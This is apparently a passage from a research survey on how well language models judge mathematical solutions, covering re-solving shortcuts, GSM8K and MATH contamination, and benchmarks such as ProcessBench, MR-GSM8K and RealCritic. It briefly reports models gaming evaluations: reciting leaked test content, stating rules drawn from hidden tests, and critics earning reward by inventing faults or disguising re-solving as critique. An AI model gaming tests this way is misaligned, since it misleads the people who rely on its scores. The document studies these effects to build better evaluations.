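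o1-preview's verdicts on flawed solutions with correct final answers show that it was doing more than re-solving. It accepted every fully correct solution in the test, so if it had judged purely by re-solving, it must have solved all of those problems. A critic that reliable at solving would accept nearly every flawed solution with a correct final answer, but o1-preview rejected 80% of them, while GPT-4o rejected 22.2%. The percentages suggest there were only nine such solutions, so o1-preview's exact rate is uncertain.

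Reasoning models have more trouble with their own work. Feng and colleagues had QwQ-32B judge 64 of its own solutions to each of a number of competition problems, and they report results for 12 that it found very hard. Only 18 of the 768 solutions to those 12 problems were correct. QwQ-32B approved 174, of which 6 (about 3%) were correct.

That figure makes QwQ-32B look worse than it was, because so few of the solutions were correct. Even a critic that judged 90% of both correct and incorrect solutions properly would be right in only about 18% of its approvals. QwQ-32B approved a third of the correct solutions and 22% of the incorrect ones, so it did only slightly better than guessing. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* similarly advises against using strong reasoning models to verify their own solutions, because training them to reason had added very little to their gains from self-verification.

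### How much of critique is solving?

A critic can sometimes recognise a correct solution that it would almost never produce. Zhao and colleagues give an example from AIME 2024, where the task is to count the triples of non-negative integers that satisfy two equations. Gemini 1.5 Pro tried the problem 200 times and reached the correct answer, 601, only once. Its answer was 1 on 124 of the attempts. Zhao and colleagues then had it judge each solution 50 times, telling it to rewrite the solution as a formal proof and look for errors.

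Gemini's approval rate was 98% for the solution with a final answer of 601 and 36% for the solutions with a final answer of 1. A critic that only re-solved the problem and compared answers would have approved 601 about 0.5% of the time and 1 about 62% of the time. Gemini must therefore have used something in the solution itself. Zhao and colleagues picked this one problem as an illustration, so it shows that a critic can do this but not how often critics do.

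Supplying an answer improved verdicts most in Krumdick and colleagues' paired test. On questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer itself, the correct reference closed about three-quarters of its gap to perfect agreement with the experts, so most of that gap came from not knowing the answer.

Supplying the solution helped much less with locating errors. In Srivatsa and colleagues' test, the reference solution closed 20% of GPT-4o's gap to a perfect score on the grade-school set and 7% on PRM800K. For every critic except Qwen2.5-72B-Math, it closed between 6% and 25% of the gap. In Feng and colleagues' test, the largest gain was for Qwen2.5-32B on flawed GSM8K solutions, where supplying the model's own solution closed about half of the gap.

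These tests used different questions and prompts, and Srivatsa and colleagues' critics couldn't write out their reasoning, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large. A critic that knows the right answer has most of what it needs to judge whether a solution is correct, at least when correctness depends only on the final answer. To find the mistake, it also has to follow the candidate's reasoning, and the training experiments show that models can get much better at this without getting better at solving.

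## Does it matter that so many test items come from GSM8K and MATH?

Many of the critique tests described so far use problems from GSM8K and MATH, which have both been public since 2021, so models may have been trained on these problems. The presence of test problems, answers or labels in a model's training data is called contamination. A critic that has memorized the answer to a problem can judge solutions by recall, which gives the same verdicts as successful re-solving without having to solve the problem.

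### Which critique tests reuse these problems

Test designers reuse old problems because each one comes with an answer and a worked solution, which makes candidate solutions much easier to label. *MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) takes all 2,999 of its items from GSM8K. Of these, 1,418 leave the problem unchanged, 222 ask for a solution in code, and 1,359 reverse the problem by giving the original answer and asking for one of the original inputs. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes its problems from the test sets of four public datasets, including GSM8K and MATH. The table shows how many items in these two tests and some others come from GSM8K and MATH.

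| Critique test | Items from GSM8K | Items from MATH | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR-GSM8K | 2,999 | 0 | 2,999 |
| CRITICBENCH | 250 | 500 | 3,825 |
| ProcessBench | 400 | 1,000 | 3,400 |
| MathCheck-GSM | 516 | 0 | 516 |
| PRM800K, complete test solutions | 0 | 90 | 90 |

Both sets that Srivatsa and colleagues used also come from GSM8K and MATH, as does part of the earlier CriticBench by Luo and colleagues.

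Some of these tests share problems. Lin and colleagues took the MATH problems in CRITICBENCH from a subset selected for PRM800K, a dataset of human labels on the steps of solutions to MATH problems. The subset appears to be MATH-500, a widely used short version of the MATH test set.

Developers also use PRM800K to train critics. Zheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on it after removing the samples whose problems also appear in ProcessBench, but they don't report how many they removed. ProcessBench uses only test problems, so PRM800K's training data must include some of the MATH test set. A developer who doesn't remove the overlapping samples trains a critic on human judgements about problems that are also in the test, although the candidate solutions are different.

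### What each leak gives a critic

If a test asks only for a verdict, the final answer is the most useful thing to leak. Suppose a critic remembers the answers to a share r of the problems and can solve a share s of the others. Its effective solving rate is then

p = r + (1 − r)s

With s = 0.5 and r = 0.8, the effective solving rate is 0.9. If, as in the earlier examples, the critic matches a candidate's wrong answer 30% of the time when its own answer is wrong, its balanced accuracy on answer-labelled items rises from 0.68 to 0.94. For a strong solver with s = 0.95, the same leak raises balanced accuracy only from 0.97 to 0.99. Contamination can therefore make a weak solver look nearly as good a critic as a strong one.

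A leaked problem statement usually helps a critic little without the answer. A leaked reference solution gives the critic both the answer and intermediate values to compare with the candidate's steps. But even with a reference solution in the prompt, most of the critics Srivatsa and colleagues tested became only modestly better at locating errors, and a memorised solution should help no more than that.

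Leaked candidate solutions probably do little harm unless their labels leak too. If both leak, a critic that has memorized the label "step 3" for a solution can answer correctly without doing any mathematics. Zheng and colleagues made the ProcessBench data public, so models trained since then may have been trained on the labels.

Some evidence suggests that models pick up scoring material from other benchmarks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of computer tasks scored by hidden tests. An automatic judge found that on 9 of 63 tasks, the model stated rules that seemed to come from the hidden tests and were not in its instructions or anything it had read while working. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one task.

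### Evidence that models have memorized GSM8K and MATH

One way to look for memorization is to test models on new problems of the same kind. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024), people wrote GSM1k, a private set of 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from a language model. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 GSM1k problems or 4.07 GSM8K problems, so the new problems were probably no harder. Yet some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorized it.

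The strongest models of the time showed almost no drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models' developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or that the models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. They favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and Mistral is unlikely to have taken special care with just one model. If they are right, a model that shows no drop may still have seen the test problems in training, but recall would probably add little to its critique scores, since it could re-solve the problems anyway.

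The evidence for MATH is more direct. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a set of newer problems, neither model did this for any problem. Similarly, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 20% of the problems from the 2024 AIME competition and none from 2025, though each year has only 30 problems.

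After seeing 60% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems, while Llama3.1-8B did so for 2.4%. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct is a better comparison, because Llama3.1-8B answered only 1.6% correctly even when it saw the whole problem. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct scored 43.6% with the full text and 15.0% with 60% of it, keeping about a third of its accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.2% with the full text and kept about three quarters. A model can evidently guess how some problems continue, but guessing is unlikely to explain all of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's result.

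The newer Qwen3 models show signs of contamination too. Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6% of the MATH-500 problems exactly, but Qwen3-14B, which was trained further as an assistant, completed only 7.4%. The further training may have erased some of the memorized text, or only made the model less likely to continue a question word for word. In the second case, this test can miss much of what an assistant model has memorized.

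Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base to solve problems, and its ProcessBench scores rose. Some of the improvement on the GSM8K and MATH parts could have come from better recall of memorized answers. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B completed 21.2% of the MATH-500 problems exactly. They also found that even random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, apparently because training improved this kind of recall.

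The strongest recent evidence that GSM8K has leaked into training data comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026). Researchers gave four base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. They counted another GSM8K test problem as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question and the correct final answer, with no part of that problem in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 80.1% of the test set, and one printed example includes the worked solutions. The other three models did it for 0.8% to 5.1%, so heavy contamination is not universal among new models.

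When the researchers marked every leaked problem wrong, ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%. The highest possible score was then 19.9%, the share of problems that ERNIE did not recite. It answered about 86% of those correctly, compared with about 92% of the problems it recited. ERNIE may also have memorized some of the problems it didn't recite, but ordinary solving could account for much of its original score.

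None of the four models recited a MATH-500 problem with its answer. According to the paper, this doesn't prove their training data was clean. If the problems were scattered across web pages in the training data, for example, a model might remember them without listing them one after another. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports signs of MATH contamination in four other small models. Their contamination scores ranged from 26.3% for Gemma-2-2B to 70.8% for Falcon3-3B-Instruct, compared with about 14.8% for the baseline, Pythia-1.4B.

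### Does judging instead of solving protect a dataset?

Zeng and colleagues argue that turning GSM8K into a judging task makes it robust to contamination. They note that models with similar GSM8K scores scored much lower on the new task, and that their scores varied much more. But any harder or less familiar task could have this effect. Some of the specialized mathematics models couldn't follow the instructions, or went back to solving the problem when the prompt included examples. Their low scores therefore don't show that remembered answers are useless for the task.

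ProcessBench better shows how much remembering answers could help a critic, because human experts checked the steps of its solutions. In its GSM8K part, 200 of the 400 solutions end in the right answer, and the experts found errors in only seven of those. A critic that only compared final answers with the ones it remembered would therefore give the correct verdict on 393 items, or 98%. In the MATH part, 94 of the 500 solutions with right answers contain an error, so the same critic would be correct on 906 of 1,000 items, or 91%. The unchanged problems in MR-GSM8K probably behave much like the GSM8K part.

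Reversing the problem doesn't remove the shortcut either. A reversed version of the baker's problem would say that she takes 117 dollars and ask how many trays she makes. The answer, 6, appears in the original problem, so a critic that remembers the problem statement can fill in the missing number even if the solution never leaked.

Requiring a critic to name and explain the first wrong step protects better against contamination, since GSM8K and MATH contain no such information about a new candidate solution. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) similarly argues that newly generated mathematical proofs can't have been in the training data of the models that judge them, although the problems and official solutions may have been. Giving the judges the official solutions raised their accuracy only slightly, and the gains were not statistically significant. The paper concludes that contamination has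 little effect on judging.

This conclusion about proofs doesn't carry over to verdicts on GSM8K and MATH, where problems have a final answer to compare. Knowing that answer can help a critic a great deal, as Krumdick and colleagues found. The protection also weakens once a benchmark's makers publish the candidate solutions and labels, because later models can train on them.

A model can also remember a dataset without being good at judging solutions to its problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a strong solver, is the assistant version of the model that completed more than half of the MATH-500 problems. Yet on the MATH part of ProcessBench, it located the first error in only 14.8% of the flawed solutions. After Zheng and colleagues trained it on PRM800K's step labels, it located 48.0%. They had removed the shared problems from the training data, but this could not remove anything the model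 had memorized earlier. Still, memorized MATH problems can't easily explain all of the improvement, because F1 also rose from 14.2 to 50.7 on the OlympiadBench part.

### Measuring the effect on critique scores

Zhang et al. and Wu et al. tested models as solvers. To measure how much contamination raises critique scores, researchers would need to compare critics that differ only in their training data.

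*Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) fine-tuned three base models, including Llama-2-7B and Gemma-4-E2B, on general instructions and problems from the GSM8K training set to produce clean models. It then produced contaminated versions using either the 1,319 GSM8K test questions or paraphrases with the same numbers and answers.

For a critique experiment, researchers could add a random half of the test problems to the training data, then have the trained model judge new candidate solutions to problems from both halves. Because the split is random, a large difference in scores would be due to contamination, not difficulty. The model would also need some training in judging solutions, since a base model may not follow the instructions.

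Researchers could train separate versions of the model on only the final answers, the full reference solutions, or candidate solutions with their step labels. If critics rely on recalled answers, the version trained only on answers should give better verdicts on the half of the test items whose answers it has seen, but it should improve little at naming the first wrong step. It should also accept more flawed solutions that reach the right answer.

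Planting false answers in the training data would be a stronger test of recall. Researchers could train one critic on the baker's problem with 126 dollars as the answer and compare it with a critic that lacked this training. If the first critic rejected a sound solution ending in 117 and accepted a flawed one ending in 126, and the second did neither, the planted answer must have changed the verdicts.

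### Fresh and altered problems

The easiest way to prevent recall is to change the wording or numbers of existing problems. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. With about 100 copies, scores on the original problems rose sharply. Rewording the problems or changing the numbers brought scores back to almost zero, the same as for uncontaminated models. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* reports a contamination score of 0.0% on a version of GSM8K that keeps the wording but redefines the arithmetic operators.

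But the largest model that Schaeffer and colleagues trained had only 344 million parameters. A much larger model might still recall the answer to a reworded problem, so changing the numbers is probably safer than changing only the wording.

Suppose the baker makes 8 trays instead of 6. She now takes in $156, and a solution that repeats the original mistake gets $192. A critic that relies on the memorized answer of $117 rejects both the correct solution and the flawed one, so its true positive rate falls. A critic that re-solves the problem gets $156 and judges both correctly. The mistake is still in step 3, so a critic that has memorized the old step label can locate it. To prevent this, the test designer has to change the mistake as well as the numbers, then recheck the labels.

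A program can generate new numbers for every test, but Zhang and colleagues note that this covers only a tiny part of the possible problems, because the variants differ only in their numbers. Writing new problems gives more variety but takes more work. Zhang and colleagues started with 2,108 problems, kept the 1,375 that passed their quality checks, and then dropped more so that the answers would be similar in size to GSM8K's. A critique test also needs step labels. For ProcessBench, at least three experts examined each solution, and Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because the experts couldn't agree.

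Recent competitions are an easier source of new problems, but the problems are new only to models trained before the competition. A private set can stay new for longer, though outsiders can't check its labels. Researchers also have to send the problems to the companies whose models they test. Zhang and colleagues sent GSM1k to these companies, expecting that they would not normally train on such data, and held back some extra problems in case the set leaked.

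Using unpublished problems doesn't stop a critic from re-solving them. By mid-2024, the best models scored above 95% on GSM8K, and frontier models did about as well on the new problems in GSM1k. A critic that solves problems at that rate can judge nearly all answer-labelled items correctly just by re-solving them.

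## Does asking for more than a verdict close the shortcut?

A critic can't recall the answer to a new problem, but it can still solve the problem itself, so some test designers ask for more than a verdict. The critic may have to name the first wrong step, explain the mistake or correct the solution. Asking for the step defeats a critic that only compares final answers, and asking for an explanation makes re-solving even less useful. Asking for a correction does very little to close the shortcut, because a critic that has solved the problem already has a correct solution to offer.

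### Naming the first wrong step

ProcessBench is the best-known test of error localisation. It has items from GSM8K and MATH, plus 1,000 from each of two collections of olympiad-level problems, OlympiadBench and OmniMath. Zheng and colleagues had twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families write the solutions. The models split their work into paragraphs very unevenly, so another model redivided the text to make each step one complete piece of reasoning.

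Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics then looked for the first error, which could be a wrong calculation, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept or a missing justification. They didn't have to solve the problems, but they hesitated when they weren't sure of the right approach, so Zheng and colleagues gave them the reference solutions and told them to still check every step. The experts still disagreed fairly often about flawed solutions. Among the GSM8K solutions that stayed in the benchmark, the first three experts agreed on 95.9% of the correct ones but only 66.7% of the flawed ones. They agreed on 47.8% of the flawed OmniMath solutions.

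A re-solver that picks a step at random whenever its answer differs from the candidate's would have a step-level F1 of about 0.30 on the GSM8K part of this test and 0.14 on the OmniMath part. This assumes, as in the earlier examples, that it solves 95% of the problems and repeats a candidate's wrong answer 30% of the time when it fails. The OmniMath score is lower because flawed solutions there are longer, averaging 8.6 steps instead of 5.3, and because many of them end in the right answer. Guessing early steps would help a little, since many of the first errors in GSM8K solutions fall within the first four steps. If they all did, and were evenly spread, guessing among those four would raise the GSM8K F1 to about 0.38.

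Real critics score much higher. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-4o scored 79.2 on the GSM8K part and 53.5 on the OmniMath part, and o1-mini scored 93.2 and 82.4. They must have used the steps in some way. On OmniMath, o1-mini located the first error in 74.8% of the flawed solutions, but only 66% of them had a wrong final answer, so it can't have relied only on mismatched final answers.

Researchers can also give critics the correct verdict and test how much it helps them locate the first error. *MR-Ben* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) did this with 100 incorrect solutions from each of seven subjects. GPT-4-Turbo located 41.6% of the first errors when told the solutions were wrong and 40.9% when not told, so nearly all of its difficulty was in finding the step. Llama3-70B improved from 14.5% to 34.6%, perhaps because it had been accepting many of the wrong solutions and now had to look for an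 error.

Recent models still struggle to locate mistakes when the work is less orderly than a mathematics solution. *CatchBench* (2026) tests whether models can identify the decisive mistake in failed runs by AI agents. GPT-5.5 identified the right step in 45.2% of the runs, and newer models still missed it in about half.

Hiding the later steps makes it harder for a critic to compare final answers. Process reward models normally score each step from the problem and the steps so far, so they can't see the candidate's final answer until the end. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) let their model see the later steps too, and the share of cases in which it placed the first error at the wrong step fell from 37.6% to 15.7%. They think this is largely because some steps look wrong until later reasoning shows why they were needed. But the later steps also contain the final answer, so the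 model may have re-solved the problem more often and compared final answers. Hiding only the final answer would help distinguish these explanations.

### Finding the step by matching numbers

As the baker's problem showed, a re-solver can often find the wrong step by comparing its own intermediate values with the candidate's, but only if both solve the problem the same way. Suppose a school hires 4 buses with 45 seats each for 150 pupils and 12 teachers, and the question is how many seats stay empty. The critic calculates 180 seats, 162 people and 18 empty seats. The candidate solution seats the pupils first, calculating 180 seats, then 180 − 150 = 30 seats left, then 30 − 12 = 28. The mistake is in step 3, but the critic never calculated 30, so it wrongly names step 2.

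Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask-Before-Detection*, measured how much the route matters. For each of 200 GSM8K problems, they made a second correct solution by rearranging the arithmetic in the usual one, for example by factoring an expression. They then inserted mistakes into both kinds of solution. The critic had to name the wrong step and the type of mistake, or recognise that the solution was correct. The table gives the critic's accuracy on the rearranged solutions with no reference solution, with a reference that took the same route, and with the usual solution as the reference.

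| Critic | No reference | Same route | Usual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.4% | 73.8% | 53.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.7% | 81.6% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.6% | 83.7% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.2% | 79.4% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.8% | 60.8% | 43.5% |

A reference solution that took the same route as the candidate's raised accuracy by 22 to 42 percentage points, while one that took a different route raised it by only 5 to 12. The larger gains are probably close to the most that matching can achieve, because the same-route reference was the candidate's own solution without the inserted mistake. A critic's own solution would rarely be so close to the candidate's.

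Even without a reference, these five critics did 7 to 10 points worse on the rearranged solutions than on the usual ones, although the prompt told them to accept any reasonable method. A critic that solves the problem in the usual way and matches values would show this gap. Li and colleagues propose another explanation, that models assign lower probability to the rearranged text and process it less well. Their results fit both explanations.

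They also found a way around the mismatch. A model turns each step of the candidate solution into a question, answers the questions itself and uses its answers as the reference. For the bus problem, it would ask how many seats remain after the pupils sit down and get 30, which matches the candidate. It would then ask how many remain after the teachers sit down and get 18, which doesn't match the candidate's 28. The model is still re-solving the problem, but it follows the candidate's steps, which comes close to checking each one.

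Some developers use matching deliberately. In *ExComm* (2026), a critic uses a reference solution that includes intermediate results, such as the output of web searches, to look for errors in the work of AI agents. The aim is to find errors as accurately as possible, not to test the critic. Matching is less useful for proofs. *RefGrader* (2025) argues that being able to solve a problem one way isn't enough to give fair partial credit to an attempt that takes a different approach. Its grading procedure works substantially better with several reference solutions.

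### Explaining the mistake

A critic that finds the wrong step by matching numbers may be unable to explain what went wrong there. MR-GSM8K tests this by requiring a verdict, the first wrong step and the reason it is wrong. MetaMath-7B, a small mathematics model, generated the candidate solutions to the benchmark's ordinary, code and reversed problems. Of these solutions, 1,428 are correct and 1,571 are incorrect.

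Zeng and colleagues combine the three parts into one number, the MR-Score:

MR-Score = w₁ × max(0, MCC) + w₂ × step accuracy + w₃ × reason accuracy

MCC is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well the verdicts match the labels:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions the critic accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. TN is the number of incorrect solutions it rejects, and FP is the number it accepts. MCC is 1 for perfect verdicts, about 0 for guessing, and 0 for a critic that accepts everything. Step accuracy is the share of incorrect solutions for which the critic names the first wrong step. Reason accuracy is the share for which it also explains the mistake correctly.

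Zeng and colleagues tried different weights in steps of 0.1 and kept the combination that spread the models' scores furthest apart. Their published scores fit weights of 0.2 for the verdict, 0.3 for the step and 0.5 for the reason. The table gives results, multiplied by 100, for models that saw no worked examples.

| Critic | Incorrect solutions rejected | MCC | Step accuracy | Reason accuracy | MR-Score |
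|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 93.8 | 16.2 | 30.6 | 20.3 | 22.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 89.8 | 30.0 | 25.2 | 19.9 | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 87.2 | 49.4 | 26.8 | 23.8 | 29.8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.8 | 63.3 | 48.8 | 46.3 | 50.5 |
| o1-mini | 95.6 | 89.0 | 67.6 | 62.2 | 69.2 |
| o1-preview | 96.8 | 86.6 | 68.3 | 65.7 | 70.7 |

Zeng and colleagues note that DeepSeek-v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet were close to GPT-4 on GSM8K itself, yet their MR-Scores are more than 20 points lower than GPT-4-Turbo's. The MR-Score's weights were chosen to separate models, which exaggerates such gaps, but this one would exist anyway because step accuracy alone differs by more than 20 points.

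GPT-4-Turbo rejected 91.8% of the incorrect solutions but located the first error in only 48.8%. A test that scores only verdicts would give it full credit for the 43% it rejected without locating the first error. GPT-3.5-Turbo has an even larger gap, but it also rejected most of the correct solutions, so many of its rejections are weak evidence that it detected an error. o1-mini doesn't have this problem, since it accepted 93.3% of the correct solutions, but it still rejected 28% of the incorrect ones without locating the first error. Re-solving the problem would produce this pattern, but so would disagreeing with the annotators about which step went wrong first.

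If a re-solver has the same 95% solving rate but guesses the step and gives no correct explanations, its MR-Score would be about 22. That is about the same as GPT-3.5-Turbo's score, although the re-solver's verdicts would be better than those of any model in the table, with an MCC of about 94. The score depends much more on the explanations if the re-solver matches values instead of guessing. If matching succeeds 80% of the time, as assumed earlier, the MR-Score would be about 42 if none of the explanations count and about 80 if they all do.

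Whether a corrected number counts as an explanation of the error depends on how strict the marker is. On the baker's problem, a re-solver could correctly write that step 3 should give 9 rolls, not 36, without mentioning that the candidate misread "half of the rest". MR-GSM8K's annotators recorded the cause of each mistake and the correct reasoning, so a strict marker should give no credit for a corrected number alone.

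### Who marks the explanations?

Having people grade explanations is slow and expensive, so Zeng and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo as a grader. It graded explanations only where the critic had already named the right step, comparing each one with the annotators' explanation. It agreed with human experts on 82% of 1,668 explanations. It rejected 82 of the 1,042 good explanations and accepted 218 of the 626 bad ones, or about 35%.

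Zeng and colleagues consider this acceptable because overall MR-Scores hardly change. GPT-4 scored 0.495 with human marking and 0.512 with automatic marking. But the marking errors matter more for critics that can locate a wrong step without understanding why it is wrong. One such critic is a version of Llama 2 70B that they trained on about 9,000 diagnoses written by GPT-4. Human markers accepted its explanations for only 30% of the errors it had located, whereas GPT-4-Turbo accepted 43%. For GPT-4's explanations, human markers accepted 82%. The trained model could locate an error much more often than it could explain it, so asking for the reason reveals a weakness that asking only for the step misses.

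Later benchmarks have stricter marking instructions. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), GPT-5.5 first reduces the known error to one specific defect, such as a false statement or a missing condition, then credits the critic only for identifying that defect. The marker in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also works from expert annotations, and its instructions forbid it from regrading the proof independently. This makes the marker less likely to approve an explanation because of its own opinion of the proof.

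The same problem arises in training. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) notes that a critic rewarded only for giving a proof the right score can earn full reward while inventing faults. It therefore trains a second model to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the score, and uses that model's judgements to train the critic. The second model must itself be a competent critic, so this approach shifts some of the difficulty to that model.

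MR-Ben applies the same three questions to 5,975 solutions in mathematics, medicine, biology, physics, chemistry, logic and coding. GPT-4-Turbo marked the explanations again, and its marks matched the authors' on 92% of a sample. Annotators found that about 60% of the solutions were wrong. Most problems are multiple choice, so a re-solver can easily compare answers, but many solutions contain few numbers to match.

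In mathematics, o1-mini had an MR-Score of 68.5, close to o1-preview's 69.8. In logic it scored only 30.7, below both o1-preview (46.1) and GPT-4-Turbo (34.1). So a critic can lose most of its advantage outside mathematics. The drop would make sense if matching values had helped o1-mini in mathematics, but o1-mini may also just be worse at logic, and Zeng and colleagues don't separate these explanations.

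### Correcting the solution

Tang and colleagues built RealCritic because their test with human readers had shown that a poor critique can still reach the right verdict. They argue that a good critique should lead to a better solution. In their benchmark, the critic goes through the solution step by step and stops at the first error. It then copies the steps before the error, corrects the wrong step and continues to a final answer. If it finds no error, it confirms the answer. The score is the share of items on which the critic ends with the correct answer.

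The benchmark has 2,093 items from eight datasets, five of mathematics problems and three of multiple-choice questions. About half of the candidate solutions are correct, so a critic that approves everything scores about 50%. To make the items harder, Tang and colleagues chose incorrect solutions from strong models, whose mistakes come with more detailed reasoning, and correct solutions from weak models, whose reasoning is often vague.

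A critic asked for a correction can still ignore the candidate solution, solve the problem itself and present the result as a correction. If it does this for every item, its score equals its solving rate, so a perfect solver gets full marks without reading any of the solutions.

Tang and colleagues acknowledge this shortcut and adjusted the prompt to discourage it. They also had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct check whether critics had solved the problem before criticising the solution, or had noticed errors and then worked around them. When people reviewed 100 critiques, 98% followed the required procedure, so Tang and colleagues made the automatic check optional. But the review shows only that the written critiques had the right form. A reasoning model such as o1-mini can solve the problem in its hidden reasoning and then write a critique to fit its answer.

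They also measured how well each model solves the problems alone. The table gives averages over the eight datasets.

| Model | Solving alone | Correcting other models' solutions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0% | 55.8% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 61.0% | +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6% | 58.7% | −8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 57.2% | −6.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 55.1% | −3.5 |
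| o1-mini | 59.3% | 65.6% | +6.3 |

Four of the six models would have scored at least as well by ignoring the candidate solution. This strengthens the objection, at least as it applies to the scoring. A developer could raise Qwen2.5-72B-Math's score by telling it not to read the solution.

The results suggest that these models weren't purely re-solving, since they would then have scored about the same whether solving problems alone or correcting solutions. On GSM8K, GPT-4o solved 94.9% of the problems alone but ended with the right answer for only 84.6% when correcting solutions. On OlympiadBench, its score rose from 36.3% alone to 45.3% when correcting, presumably because it accepted some correct solutions that it couldn't have produced. It would still have scored higher on OlympiadBench by approving every solution.

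Part of o1-mini's gain, which looks like the best evidence that critique adds something to solving, may be an artefact. Working alone, o1-mini scored only 20.1% on College Math, about half of what the other five models scored. When it reviewed its own solutions, its score rose to 44.1%. It scored 81.3% on MATH, so it probably didn't find College Math that much harder than the other models did. Some of its answers may have been in a form that the marking program couldn't read, and a second attempt would have fixed this without any critique. On the multiple-choice questions in MMLU-STEM, o1-mini's score fell from 81.8% alone to 56.5% when it corrected other models' solutions.

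Removing the correct candidate solutions would stop critics from earning marks by approving everything, and Tang and colleagues ran such a test on three models. Llama 3.1 70B corrected 41.5% of the incorrect solutions, Qwen2.5-72B 39.7% and Qwen2.5-72B-Math 37.5%. But re-solving is still an advantage in this test, because a critic that solves the problem gets full credit.

A better test might have a weaker model make the correction, using only the critic's comments on the original solution. Researchers would have to remove any final answer from those comments, or the weaker model could copy it. They could then compare its corrections with those it makes without comments. Better corrections would suggest that the critique contained useful information about the mistake, although a critic could still pass on parts of its own solution as advice.

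### What each demand blocks and costs

The table compares the demands for the same re-solver, with and without matching. The scores use different scales.

| What the critic must give | Re-solver's score | What the demand blocks | What it leaves open | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Balanced accuracy of 0.97 | Guessing | Comparing final answers | Final answer |
| First wrong step | F1 of 0.30 on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, or about 0.83 with matching | Comparing only final answers | Matching intermediate values | First wrong step, from experts |
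| Step and reason | MR-Score of 22, or 42 to 80 with matching | Finding a step without understanding the mistake, if marking is strict | Vague reasons that a lenient marker accepts | Step and written reason, plus marking of every explanation |
| Corrected solution | 95% | Approving or rejecting everything | Solving the problem afresh | Final answer |

Demands that block more of the shortcut also take more work to label. ProcessBench needed at least three experts for every solution. For MR-GSM8K, two annotators labelled each solution, supervisors settled disagreements, and half of the items went through another round of checks. A person or a model must then grade every new critic's explanations. RealCritic avoids nearly all of this work, but only because it goes back to comparing final answers.

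Planting mistakes in correct solutions is a cheaper way to get labels for which step is wrong and why, since whoever plants a mistake knows both. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 do this to make training data, and experts found that more than 90% of the resulting diagnoses were accurate. Occasionally GPT-4 made a change that wasn't a mistake, such as rewriting 8/3 as 2 and 2/3.

Planted mistakes also make matching easier. If the designer plants the mistake in the dataset's reference solution, the steps before it follow the usual route, so a critic that solves the problem the same way only has to find the first number that differs. Li and colleagues' results suggest that matching would be much less effective on mistakes planted in less common solutions.

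## Does a test work better when the final answer gives nothing away?

Test designers can choose items whose final answer doesn't show whether the candidate solution is sound. They can collect flawed solutions that still reach the right answer, or use problems that ask for a proof. Comparing final answers doesn't help a critic on such items, but experts disagree more often about which solutions are flawed, and labelling takes much longer. Adding controls to existing tests takes less work. Critics can still compare final answers on those tests, but the controls can show how much of a score this could explain.

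### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Suppose a problem asks for the largest number C such that a + b ≥ C√(ab) for all positive a and b. The answer is 2. A candidate solution tries some values:

1. If a = 1 and b = 1, the inequality becomes 2 ≥ C.
2. If a = 1 and b = 4, it becomes 5 ≥ 2C, so C is at most 2.5.
3. If a = 1 and b = 9, it becomes 10 ≥ 3C, so C is at most about 3.33.
4. The lowest of these limits is 2, so C = 2.

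The arithmetic and the answer are correct, but the solution has a right-answer flaw. It shows that C can't be more than 2, but not that 2 works for every a and b, because an untested pair might give a lower limit. A sound solution would add that (√a − √b)² is never negative, which rearranges to a + b ≥ 2√(ab). A critic that solves the problem itself or remembers the answer gets 2 and accepts the solution.

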